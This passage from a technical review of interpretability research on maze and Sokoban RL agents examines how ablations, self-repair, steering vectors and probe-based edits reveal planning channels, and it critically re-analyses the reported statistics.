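The cheese-tracking channels are halfway through the network. Another researcher looked for the source of the agent's wrong turns in the last convolutional layer before the dense layers that choose the action. The researcher first compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese is "up" in the first and "right" in the second. The activations of channel 121 summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. With the same comparison, the researcher also found channels for other directions, such as channel 73 for "right".

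The researcher then put the agent at decision squares in random mazes and kept the cases in which a direction channel's total was above 30. For channel 73, the results in percent were:

| | Cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes right | 98 | 98 |
| Agent goes right and the cheese is that way | 98 | 33 |

The later layers process the channel the same way in both settings. In mazes like those in training, a high total reliably indicates the way to the cheese, but in other mazes it often indicates the way to the corner. The error therefore arises in whatever drives the direction channels, not in the layers that turn them into an action.

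To test whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the researcher zeroed it in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. Zero is a reasonable replacement because the channel is often close to zero anyway. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the ablation. But the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and seldom needs to go up to reach the cheese, so weakening any tendency to go up would probably have helped. The experiment confirms that the channel pushes the agent upward, but it doesn't show that the channel is responsible for corner-seeking in particular. Repeating it with the cheese in the top-left corner, where going up is usually right, would show how much the same ablation hurts.

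### Clearing the Sokoban network's memory

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels in the Sokoban network store the plan from one step to the next, using an ablation that removes a channel's memory but keeps the channel itself. At each step, they set the stored value of the chosen channels to zero and recomputed their activations from the previous observation alone. The channels could then hold whatever the network can compute from one observation, with help from the intact channels, but nothing built up over many steps. This also keeps the activations closer to normal than simply zeroing them would.

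| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would be unfair, since clearing more channels does more damage even if all channels matter equally. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of channels, clearing 59 channels as unimportant as those in the last row would cause a loss of about 17%. The loss may not grow in proportion, but the middle row matches the number of channels, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. Clearing path channels then causes about four times as much loss as clearing the same number of other channels. This comparison doesn't match the two groups for activation size, so part of the gap could arise because clearing path channels disturbs the hidden state more.

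The 10.5% measures the value of the other channels' memory, not their overall importance. Sixteen of these channels represent the agent's next action or the positions of objects. Clearing their memory should do little harm, because the network can recompute the next action from the path channels and get the objects' positions from the observation. The agent still can't act without the next-action channels.

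It is still unclear what the lost memory contained. The other 21 channels in this group have no label, but their activations correlate with future moves, so they may be more useful than Taufeeque and colleagues suggest in describing them as "not very useful". Taufeeque and colleagues also list behavior that their account can't explain. For example, the agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another box and later returns to the first. The unlabeled channels might help keep track of such switches. Clearing these channels separately from the 16 labeled ones would show whether they account for the loss.

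### Which parts of the memory matter

Taufeeque and colleagues also used mean ablation to simplify the network's equations. In the ConvLSTM update, c(new) = f × c(old) + i × j and h(new) = o × tanh(c(new)), they replaced one quantity at a time with its average, in all three layers, and measured the fall in the solve rate:

| Quantity replaced by its average | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| Cell state c, at the first tick of each step | 21.28% |
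| Forget gate f | 2.66% |
| i, j, o or the hidden state h (each separately) | 100% |

Since the network still solves most levels without a varying c(old) or f, Taufeeque and colleagues replace the product f × c(old) with a constant μ, the average of f times the average of c:

c(new) ≈ μ + i × j

h(new) ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j)

In this version, the plan passes from one step to the next only through h, which the kernels read when they compute i, j and o. The weights are therefore much easier to interpret, because the analyst can follow the kernels from h to h and ignore a second memory.

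With the simplified equation, the network fails on 21% of the levels it normally solves, so the equation describes the usual mechanism but omits something that matters on a sizable minority of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found one exception, the next-action channels, which need the forget gate to accumulate the next move. The 100% results show that the network can't work without these quantities, but replacing an entire gate in every layer is too drastic to reveal which of them carries more of the plan.

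The cell-state result is also relevant to the probes of Bush and colleagues, which decode plans from c in the 8×8 network. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that c and h look very similar in the 10×10 network, so a probe on c could decode a plan that the network mostly carries forward through h.

### When other components make up for the loss

Ablating a component can do little damage even if the component was important. In language models, other components often compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) is ablated, another layer compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so could make a model robust to missing parts.

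Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They compared the fall in the score of the correct next word with the amount that the head itself had been adding to that score:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is common but usually incomplete, though it varies greatly from word to word and sometimes more than makes up for the loss. Perhaps 30% of it comes from normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size and so amplifies what is left after an ablation. The Sokoban network's equations contain no such step, so the network lacks this source of self-repair.

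*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly single ablations can mislead. Three attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 help it complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing all three changes the margin between the correct and the competing name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all the heads' separate effects.

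To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a component grows once the main components are gone. This score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact network. The AUC fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups emerge only when the main heads are missing.

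Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They varied a main component's signal in steps and found that the contribution of a later component r follows a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ,

where λ is the dose defined above. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. A component with a negative slope pushes against the main signal all the time, and its opposition fades as that signal weakens. A true backup should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise. The lines also predicted doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, which favors constant opposition, at least for the components they selected. On either account, ablating one component at a time underestimates its importance.

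No published study appears to have tested self-repair in a model-free policy network. The closest evidence is in *How Do You Act?* (2020), a study of reinforcement learning agents on control tasks. In one task, the agent performed no worse when the researchers removed 30% of the units in its first layer. They point out that those units may have been unused, or that other units may have held the same information. Similarly, zeroing channel 55 alone in the maze network only slightly weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese, which is unsurprising if at least ten other channels also track the cheese.

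When a network has several copies of a channel, removing one may have little effect even if no other component changes its behavior. For example, if three copies each add 1 to a sum that the network passes through tanh, the output is 0.995 with all three, 0.964 with two, and 0 with none. An analyst who removed one copy at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

Compensation in the other sense is also plausible in Sokoban, because competing paths suppress one another, and erasing the strongest may let another take over. The memory ablation is weak evidence against strong backups among the path channels. Clearing 37 of them reduced performance by 41.3%, or 1.1 points per channel, and clearing the remaining 22 reduced it by only another 16.3 points, or 0.7 points per channel. If there were strong backups, clearing the last channels should have reduced performance more per channel than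 clearing the first. But some levels may be easy enough to solve without memory, which would limit the total loss and produce the same pattern. A better test would clear the path channels for one direction in each layer separately, then in all layers together, and compare the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses.

### Choosing what to measure

The same ablation can look large or small depending on the outcome measure. The simplest measure is how often the most likely action changes, but it ignores how much the probabilities change. If the probability of going up falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of going right rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the most likely action is still "up". If the two probabilities start at 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of only 0.02 reverses them.

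Total variation distance measures the size of the change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, which is 0.3 in the first example and 0.02 in the second. But averaging it over a whole maze hides large changes at the few squares where the decision matters. In a maze with 200 open squares, a distance of 0.8 at the fork and zero elsewhere averages to 0.004, or 0.4%. This helps explain why the cheese-tracking channels produced a contrast of 40% to 11% at decision squares but only 1.26% to 0.88% over all squares. Reporting the distance at the decision square alone would be more informative.

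Neither measure accounts for how much change was possible. Researchers who patch language models often divide by the largest change they could expect, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026):

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" is the output on the input that supplies the activations, "corrupted" is the output on the input that receives them, and "patched" is the output after the swap. The result is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the clean output. For the maze agent, an analyst could move the real cheese, record how the action probabilities change, and express the swap's effect as a share of that change. The analyst would have to leave out mazes where moving the cheese barely changes those probabilities, because the denominator would be close to zero.

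Solve rate measures what the agent achieves over a whole episode, including the consequences of its changed moves, which can differ greatly from the immediate effect. A Sokoban agent that takes a wrong step across open floor can step back, but one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) removes parts of a robot policy's input and then lets the policy continue from the altered situation. Across 30 manipulation tasks, this showed which inputs matter for success more faithfully than the immediate change in action did. However, solve rate can't show what went wrong, because an agent that has lost its plan and an agent that can no longer see walls may fail equally often. It also misses an ablation that makes the agent slower but still successful, so the number of steps is worth recording too.

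A large effect can also result from where researchers intervene. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) inserted activations from one task into a robot policy viewing another task's scene, and the policy reproduced the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a physical arm, inserting random directions instead never worked, so the content of the activations matters. But the researchers inserted them into the part of the network that generates the movements, and the closer a swap is to the output, the less surprising it is that the behavior follows. For the same reason, success close to 100% with the Sokoban network's next-action channels reveals little about how the network arrived at its plan.

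## Steering the agent by editing its hidden state

Steering tests an explanation of an agent more strictly than ablation does. Ablation can show that an agent needs a channel, but losing a channel can make the agent fail in many ways. In steering, the analyst first states what the agent should do differently, such as walk to a certain square or push a box left, and then edits activations to cause that behavior. If the explanation is wrong, the agent should either behave as before or break down, and should rarely do what the analyst predicted.

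### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edit overwrites chosen activations with chosen values:

a(channel, row, column) ← v

The analyst has to know beforehand what the channel stands for and where on the grid it stores it.

Another kind of edit needs less knowledge. The analyst records the activations on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that differ in one respect, and adds the difference to the network's activations during a run:

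a′(x) = a(x) + α × (a(x₁) − a(x₂))

Researchers call this difference a steering vector. α sets its strength, and a negative α subtracts it. Unlike patching, which replaces the current activations, adding a steering vector shifts them. The vector usually covers every channel in a layer, so the analyst doesn't have to work out which ones matter.

A trained probe supplies the vector for the remaining kind of edit. To make the network represent class k at a square, the analyst adds the probe's weights for that class to the activations there:

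g′ = g + w_k

The probe's score for class k is w_k · g, so adding w_k to g raises the score by w_k · w_k, the squared length of w_k. Because the edit always raises the probe's score at that square, only the agent's behavior can show whether the network uses the same information.

A fixed addition may be too weak on one board and too strong on another. In their 2024 work on the 10×10 Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues instead raised the score to a target level t, using the smallest change that would do so:

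h′ = h + (w_k / |w_k|²) × max(0, t − w_k · h)

With t = 30, a score of 4 rises to 30, and a score of 35 stays the same. The intervention also sets the scores of the competing directions to zero.

### Redirecting the maze agent with one number

Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that point in the network unchanged. They chose 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited position, even when this meant ignoring the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

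To measure the effect, they calculated the normalized path probability of each square. Take the shortest path from the start to the square, and let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that the policy gives to the correct move at each of its n steps. The normalized path probability is their geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A policy that gives every correct move a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 whether the path has five steps or fifty. Without the root, distant squares would have tiny scores just because the paths to them are longer.

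Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the results. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. Stronger edits to a single channel did not match the effect of editing several. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits.

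These averages are hard to interpret on their own, because the measure gives little weight to the decision that matters most, which is the branch the agent takes at a fork. Most steps in a maze run along corridors, and a competent agent gets those right wherever it is heading. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the policy gives the correct move a probability of 0.95 at every step except one fork, where the probability is 0.01. The agent will almost never reach the target directly, yet the path scores 0.76, which is higher than either average.

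Mini and colleagues found that editing seven of the channels raised the agent's score above that of the unedited policy, however far the target lay from the path to the top-right corner. The absolute scores still fell as the target got farther from that path. One member of the team guessed, without running the numbers, that editing about eleven activations sends the agent to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time. If so, the edits fall well short of the 75% success rate that the team had asked readers to forecast. Eleven activations are also more than the 0.01% that the question allowed.

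### Subtracting the cheese, adding the corner

The cheese vector is the agent's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese, with the agent at the start in both. When Mini and colleagues subtracted this vector from the agent's activations in 100 mazes, the agent became substantially less likely to step toward the cheese at the decision square.

At the agent's starting square, this result is guaranteed, because subtracting (with cheese − without cheese) from the activations with cheese leaves exactly the activations without it. But Mini and colleagues kept subtracting the same vector as the agent moved, and at other squares the subtraction no longer gives exactly the activations without cheese. A random vector of similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its size.

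The vector mostly seems to hide the cheese from the agent. In two of the illustrated mazes, subtracting it produced the same behavior as deleting the cheese from the image, though in a third it did not. A vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. A vector that reduced the agent's general tendency to seek cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

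Adding the cheese vector did not change how likely the agent was to go for the cheese. To compute the top-right vector, Mini and colleagues edited a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. (Their main text gives the opposite order, but the order in their appendix fits the vector's name and effect.) Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

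Reversing the sign of α does not reverse the effect of either vector, so the later layers do not respond to these vectors in proportion to α, and neither vector can simply be scaled to raise or lower the strength of a goal. The same explanation may account for both asymmetries. The cheese is already in the maze, so the edit can remove its signal, but adding more of that signal has no effect if the later layers only detect whether cheese is present. The original maze has no path to the extreme corner, so the edit can add the path's signal but has none to remove. Probabilities near 1 also have little room to rise, but this can't be the whole reason adding the cheese vector fails, since the unedited agent often ignores the cheese.

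For the top-right vector, Mini and colleagues instead propose that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner, which the vector raises. If edits can raise this priority but not lower it, that would need further explanation. Other values of α did not appreciably change the effect of either vector. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, so the two edits do not seem to interfere.

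### A belief about the cheese or a goal

Mini and colleagues call what they found a goal representation. When they first posted their results online, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, since it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. An agent that already seeks cheese will go wherever it believes the cheese is.

One of the two team members who answered argued that the channels are more than copies of one belief, because they seem to feed different computations that each encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 can steer the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

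The other reply was that a cheese-seeking "motivation" is just a part of the network that draws the agent toward a target that moves with the cheese. On this view, changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its motivation. Any motivation would also, if examined closely enough, consist of steps that don't look like motivation. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, whose plans might depend on its beliefs in complicated ways. The team member agreed.

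The second reply makes the dispute partly about wording, but the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. Suppose a network were trained to approach an object when the floor is blue and avoid it when the floor is red. Raising a channel's activation at some square should attract the agent on both floors if the channel marks a place to go, but should repel it on red floors if the channel records the object's position. This test can't be run on the maze agent, because it had no reason to avoid cheese in training and so had only one use for the cheese's position.

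The limited evidence favors describing the channels as a belief about the cheese's position rather than a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and the vector works only near the position where Mini and colleagues computed it. They conclude in their appendix that the subtraction probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at that location. The differences between channels 42 and 55 show that later layers use the position in more than one way, which is compatible with either description. All of these results can be described without calling the channels a goal, by saying that they track the cheese's position and that later layers use it to choose moves.

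### Steering Sokoban onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues used the vectors from their single-square probes to edit the plans of the 8×8 Sokoban network. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent takes the short one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, both routes lead the agent to the area with the boxes. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route.

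At every step, Bush and colleagues added the vector for NEVER to the agent's hidden state at the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at one square to start the agent or the box along the long route, and stopped adding it once that first move had happened. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so an edit that only disrupted the agent's behavior would count as a failure.

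For comparison, they repeated everything with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The figures are success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five probes:

| Layer edited | Agent path, trained | Agent path, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
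| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. Five success rates of 0, 0, 10, 50 and 90%, for instance, would have a mean of 30% and a spread about as large as those for agent paths. So some random vectors probably worked on most levels and others on hardly any. Random vectors may work because the levels have only two routes, and disturbing the activations along one could be enough to send the agent down the other. The evidence that the vector's direction matters is therefore strongest for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked, and weakest for boxes in layer 1.

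The small standard deviations for trained probes can also make the results look more certain than they are, because they show only that retraining the probe makes little difference. Each set of 200 levels consists of 25 layouts in eight orientations. Testing different orientations is informative because the network has separate channels for different directions, but if the edit fails on a layout in one orientation, it is likely to fail in others. A success rate of 80.6% would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points with 200 independent levels and about 7.9 with 25, and the true uncertainty lies between the two.

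Bush and colleagues then varied the edit and found that vectors of intermediate strength worked best. Adding direction vectors at more squares of the long route helped when the edit was weak but hurt when it was strong, probably because the activations then moved too far from anything the network normally computes. Dropping the NEVER vectors reduced success in both kinds of level, but much more for agent paths than for box routes. The high scores for agent paths therefore depend heavily on closing the short route, whereas a box can often be redirected just by changing its first planned push.

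Bush and colleagues also decoded the network's plan four steps into edited episodes and found that it followed the long route. At the edited squares, the edit itself partly produces this result, because adding w_k raises the probe's score for class k. The arrows decoded at unedited squares are better evidence, because the network computed them without a direct edit there.

### Helping the agent solve levels it fails

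In the route experiments, the edits made the agent do worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it do better, again using 200 levels made from 25 layouts. These levels were like the corridor puzzles described earlier, in which pushing the near box onto the near target blocks the way to the far one. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps, but it solved the great majority when given them.

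One edit added a vector at the corridor entrance to indicate that the agent would step in there. Another added a vector at the near box to indicate that the agent would push it out of the way. Bush and colleagues repeated these edits at every tick until the box moved. Both kinds of edit let the agent solve levels without any thinking steps.

General disruption is a less plausible explanation for this result, because the agent has to complete the whole puzzle. But the edit only needs to prevent one push that would make the puzzle unsolvable. Once the near box is out of the way, the network can plan the rest as usual, with more time. The experiment therefore shows that a planned move at one square can improve an early decision, but it does not show how much of the later solution depended on the edit.

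The results also differed by layer. In layer 2, indicating that the agent would enter the corridor worked very well, but indicating the push worked no better than random vectors. In layer 3, indicating the push worked much better than indicating the agent's step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and that layer 3 still revises box routes but no longer checks for such conflicts. This would explain the pattern, but so might other divisions of labor between the layers, and the evidence comes from 25 layouts and one network.

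### Changing single moves on ordinary levels

Handmade levels make it easy to define success, but they may not resemble the positions in which planning is hard. Taufeeque and colleagues instead edited the 10×10 network's hidden state on the hard Boxoban levels. Their causal score is the share of edits that change the agent's action as intended.

Taufeeque and colleagues reported two versions of this score. The average score counts each attempted change separately. The best-case score allows three attempts, one for each alternative direction, and counts a success if any of them works. They introduced the best-case score because the network seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. For example, it avoided pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to come off the wall to reach its target.

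In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the test again on 10,000 transitions, editing individual channels according to their labels. They counted a success when the agent took any alternative action they targeted, so their scores are also best-case. The probe scores they give for comparison, 82.5% and 20.7%, are the best-case figures from 2024.

| What the researchers edited | Average score | Best-case score |
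|---|---|---|
| Box directions, by probe | 49.3 ± 2.0% | 82.5 ± 2.5% |
| Box-movement channels | not reported | 86.3 ± 2.1% |
| Agent directions, by probe | 7.1 ± 0.3% | 20.7 ± 0.7% |
| Agent-movement channels | not reported | 53.2 ± 2.1% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | not reported | 88.1 ± 1.9% |
| Next target, by probe | 4.6 ± 0.8% | 13.2 ± 2.0% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | not reported | 98.9 ± 0.4% |
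| Next-action channels that cover the board | not reported | 99.7 ± 0.2% |

Allowing three attempts raises a score considerably even if nothing else changes. If each attempt to redirect a box succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87% of the time. For agent directions, the same calculation raises the success rate from 7.1% to 19.8%. The reported best-case scores are close to these figures, so they don't by themselves support the idea that the network resists harmful pushes. The average score better measures whether an analyst can make the agent do one particular thing, and for boxes it is about half.

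For box movement, editing channels has little or no advantage over using the probe. The ranges overlap (84.2 to 88.4% for the channels, 80.0 to 85.0% for the probe). If both are 95% intervals, the gap of 3.8 points has a margin of error of about 3.3, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The levels probably differed too, since the 2025 work normally uses the medium-difficulty set. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the scores that probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal. That conclusion is too strong for boxes, because the probe's edits worked nearly as well.

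Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for editing with the agent probe. This gap is far too large to be noise, and it supports Taufeeque and colleagues' view that the probe gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the agent's path. Editing the channels still fails almost half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but their score includes steps on which it is. Scoring only the steps without a push would show whether this accounts for the failures.

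None of these numbers can be compared directly with those of Bush and colleagues, although Taufeeque and colleagues call their next-action scores the state of the art relative to both earlier studies. Bush and colleagues tried to make a different network solve a whole level by one prescribed route, and they edited many squares at every step, on levels built to contain exactly two options. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change a single move, accepted any of several alternatives, and took their positions from ordinary play. A score of 80.6% on the first task could therefore be a better or worse result than 86.3% on the second. Taufeeque and colleagues also list no scores for random directions, so it is unclear how often a random edit of the same size would have counted as a success.

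An edit may also have to be repeated to keep steering the agent. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing the hidden state to favor a poor plan, the 10×10 network usually formed a better one and followed it. They had edited only the square where the box or agent stood, so the rest of the board still held the original plan, and the network could rebuild from that. This probably explains why Bush and colleagues had to keep blocking the short route throughout the episode.

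### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They drop the usual requirement that the agent consult an explicit model of its environment. Their conclusion that the 8×8 network plans depends on the network meeting all three conditions.

The steering experiments most directly test whether the agent's internal representations influence its behavior. The evidence is good for box movements, since changing the represented push changes the actual push, on handmade levels in one network and on ordinary levels in another. The evidence is weaker for the agent's own path, because much of the effect came from blocking the alternative path and the probe's edits rarely worked on ordinary levels.

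The network also forms what can reasonably be called a plan, though it only loosely fits Bush and colleagues' definition of plans as sequences of potential future actions. The decoded map of box routes often leaves out the order of the actions, although the 10×10 network's separate channels for near and distant moves provide some of that order.

Evaluation has the weakest support of the three. Bush and colleagues support it with examples in which the decoded route changes, but a network could drop a blocked route without comparing it with anything. Making a network follow a given plan doesn't test evaluation, because an agent that always followed the first plan it formed could be steered just as easily.

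Edits to the 10×10 network come closer to testing whether it evaluates routes. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that path channels often become negative at walls and that nearby parts of a planned route then fade. To test whether the negative values cause the fading, they searched 512 levels for planned squares whose activation fell by more than half in one step after a neighboring square had turned negative. They then replaced the negative value with a positive one of the same size. The planned square kept its activation in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. In one level they illustrate, the edited network planned a route straight through a wall. The network therefore has a mechanism that removes routes because they are impossible, which is a basic form of evaluation.

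It is more doubtful that the network also picks the better of two possible routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target by a path of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both paths into the initial hidden state, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network extends all its routes at about the same speed, so in ordinary play a shorter route usually connects first. At least in this level, the network seems to prefer short routes because they connect first, not because it estimates their length.

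The second condition is therefore partly met, if results from the 10×10 network carry over to the 8×8 one. The network predicts some consequences of routes, such as a collision with a wall, and discards routes based on those predictions. Someone who requires an agent to compare plans by their expected reward could reasonably say that these agents don't plan.

### Edits that work through unused pathways

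An edit can also change behavior exactly as predicted without acting on the mechanism the network normally uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in 2023 for interventions that replace activations along a single direction, and called it an interpretability illusion.

Two imaginary channels are enough to produce this effect. Channel A is +1 when the agent is about to push a box up and −1 when it is about to push one down, but no later weight uses it. Channel B is always 0 in ordinary play, but a later weight would add 4 × B to the score for "up". The network computes its choice between up and down elsewhere. On a "down" board, (A, B) is (−1, 0), and on an "up" board it is (1, 0).

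Suppose an analyst picks the direction halfway between the channels, v = (1, 1)/√2. Along this direction, the "down" board has the value −1/√2 and the "up" board has 1/√2. To give the "down" board the "up" board's value, the analyst adds √2 × v, or (1, 1), which changes the channels to (0, 1). Channel B is now active for the first time, and the score for "up" rises by 4.

The direction predicts the agent's move perfectly because of A, and editing it changes the move as expected because of B. Yet swapping either channel alone does not change the move, because A has no effect on the output and B has the same value on both boards. An analyst can check for this problem by splitting a direction into the part that affects later computation and the part that does not. If an edit stops working when the second part is removed, the edit relied on turning a correlation into a signal in a dormant channel.

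Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the language model GPT-2, including on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They searched for directions by optimizing for a change in the output, and such a search will find dormant pathways if they produce that change. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of the illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitively correct explanations. They attributed the cases in GPT-2 to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The arithmetic above holds whichever side is right about how to define the illusion and how often it occurs in practice. In 2025, Grant and colleagues proposed guarding against dormant pathways with an additional training objective that keeps edited activations closer to normal ones.

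The maze and Sokoban researchers were less exposed to the problem because they chose channels by looking at them and fitted probes to predict labels, rather than searching for directions that changed behavior. They tuned only the strength of the edits. Giving weight to a channel that is always inactive also wouldn't help a probe predict labels.

A probe may give a large weight to a channel that varies only slightly, if the small variations help it predict. Suppose a channel normally varies by 0.05 and the probe gives it a weight of 2. Adding the probe's vector then moves the channel by forty times its usual range, and later layers may respond in ways that never matter in ordinary play. The difference between the average activations for two classes would be a safer vector, since it moves each channel only as far as the channel normally differs between them. In language models, Samuel Marks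 and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that vectors of this kind influenced the output more than those from ordinary probes.

Bush and colleagues also tried random vectors. If any edit of that size could redirect a box through unused pathways, random vectors should have worked about as well as trained ones, but in layer 3 they almost never did, which is partial evidence against that explanation. The evidence is weaker for the agent's path, where some random vectors seem to have worked often. For the single activation in channel 55, an analyst could compare +5.5 with the values that real cheese produces in that channel and repeat the edit at a typical value. If the agent still went to the chosen square, the edit would be much more likely to work the way the network normally does.

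## Reading the algorithm from the weights

Steering shows that the path channels drive a Sokoban agent, but not how a route gets into them. In *Interpreting learned search*, an early version of the paper on path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced this process in the convolution kernels of the 10×10 network. Bush and colleagues had already inferred from decoded pictures of the 8×8 network that routes grow from boxes and targets at the same time. The 10×10 network's kernels show how such growth can happen.

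The network has too many kernels for a person to read them all. Even after the simplification below, each layer computes three gates of 32 channels each from 64 channels of hidden state, which takes 6,144 kernels per layer and 18,432 in the whole network, not counting the encoder. Taufeeque and colleagues ranked the inputs to each gate channel by direct effect, the largest amount that an input adds at any square of the board, and looked at the kernels of the top-ranked inputs. This ranking favors inputs with a large effect in one place, so it may miss a mechanism that works through many small contributions.

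### The equations that remain

The gate ablations described earlier allow an analyst to drop the forget gate and the old cell state, at the cost of the levels that need them. With ∗ for convolution and σ for a function that squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, each layer then computes

i = tanh(Eᵢ ∗ x + Aᵢ ∗ h(below) + Bᵢ ∗ h(old) + bᵢ)

j = σ(Eⱼ ∗ x + Aⱼ ∗ h(below) + Bⱼ ∗ h(old) + bⱼ)

o = tanh(Eₒ ∗ x + Aₒ ∗ h(below) + Bₒ ∗ h(old) + bₒ)

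h(new) ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j)

Here x is the picture of the board, h(old) is the layer's output from the previous tick, and μ is a constant for each channel. h(below) is the output of the layer below or, for the bottom layer, the top layer's output from the previous tick. The equations leave out pool-and-inject and a channel that marks the edge of the board.

Because the output is a product, the sign of a single kernel is weak evidence of its effect. With μ = 0, o = 0.5, i = 0.6 and j = 0.9, the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.54), or about 0.25. If o and i both change sign, the output stays the same. If j falls to 0.05 instead, the output drops to about 0.015, so j can switch a channel off whatever the values of o and i. An analyst therefore has to look at the kernels into all three gates before deciding whether one channel excites or inhibits another.

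### How the encoder starts a path

The picture of the board passes through two 4×4 convolutions before it reaches the gates, which apply 3×3 kernels of their own. There is no nonlinearity between these steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply them out into one kernel per gate channel:

E = W(gate) ∗ W(second encoder layer) ∗ W(first encoder layer)

Two 4×4 kernels applied in sequence cover 7×7 squares, and the 3×3 kernel widens this to 9×9. The merged kernel therefore has 81 weights for each of the three color channels and reaches four squares in every direction. It computes exactly what the separate layers do, except at the edge of the board, where padding makes it slightly wrong. Because it maps colors directly to gates, there is no need to interpret individual encoder channels, which may not be interpretable.

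In the picture, agents are green, boxes are brown, targets are red, and only empty floor has much blue. Walls are black, with a value of zero in all three color channels, so a merged kernel can detect a wall only by the absence of color.

The typical merged kernel for a channel that represents pushes to the right adds activation at a box and on a few squares to the right of it. It also adds activation on the squares to the left of a target, because a push to the right from any of them brings a box closer to that target. The kernels for the other directions follow the same pattern. However, the kernel the researchers show for L0H17, a "right" channel, starts paths only at the box and the agent. By the second tick of a level, the path channels hold short pieces of the route at both ends.

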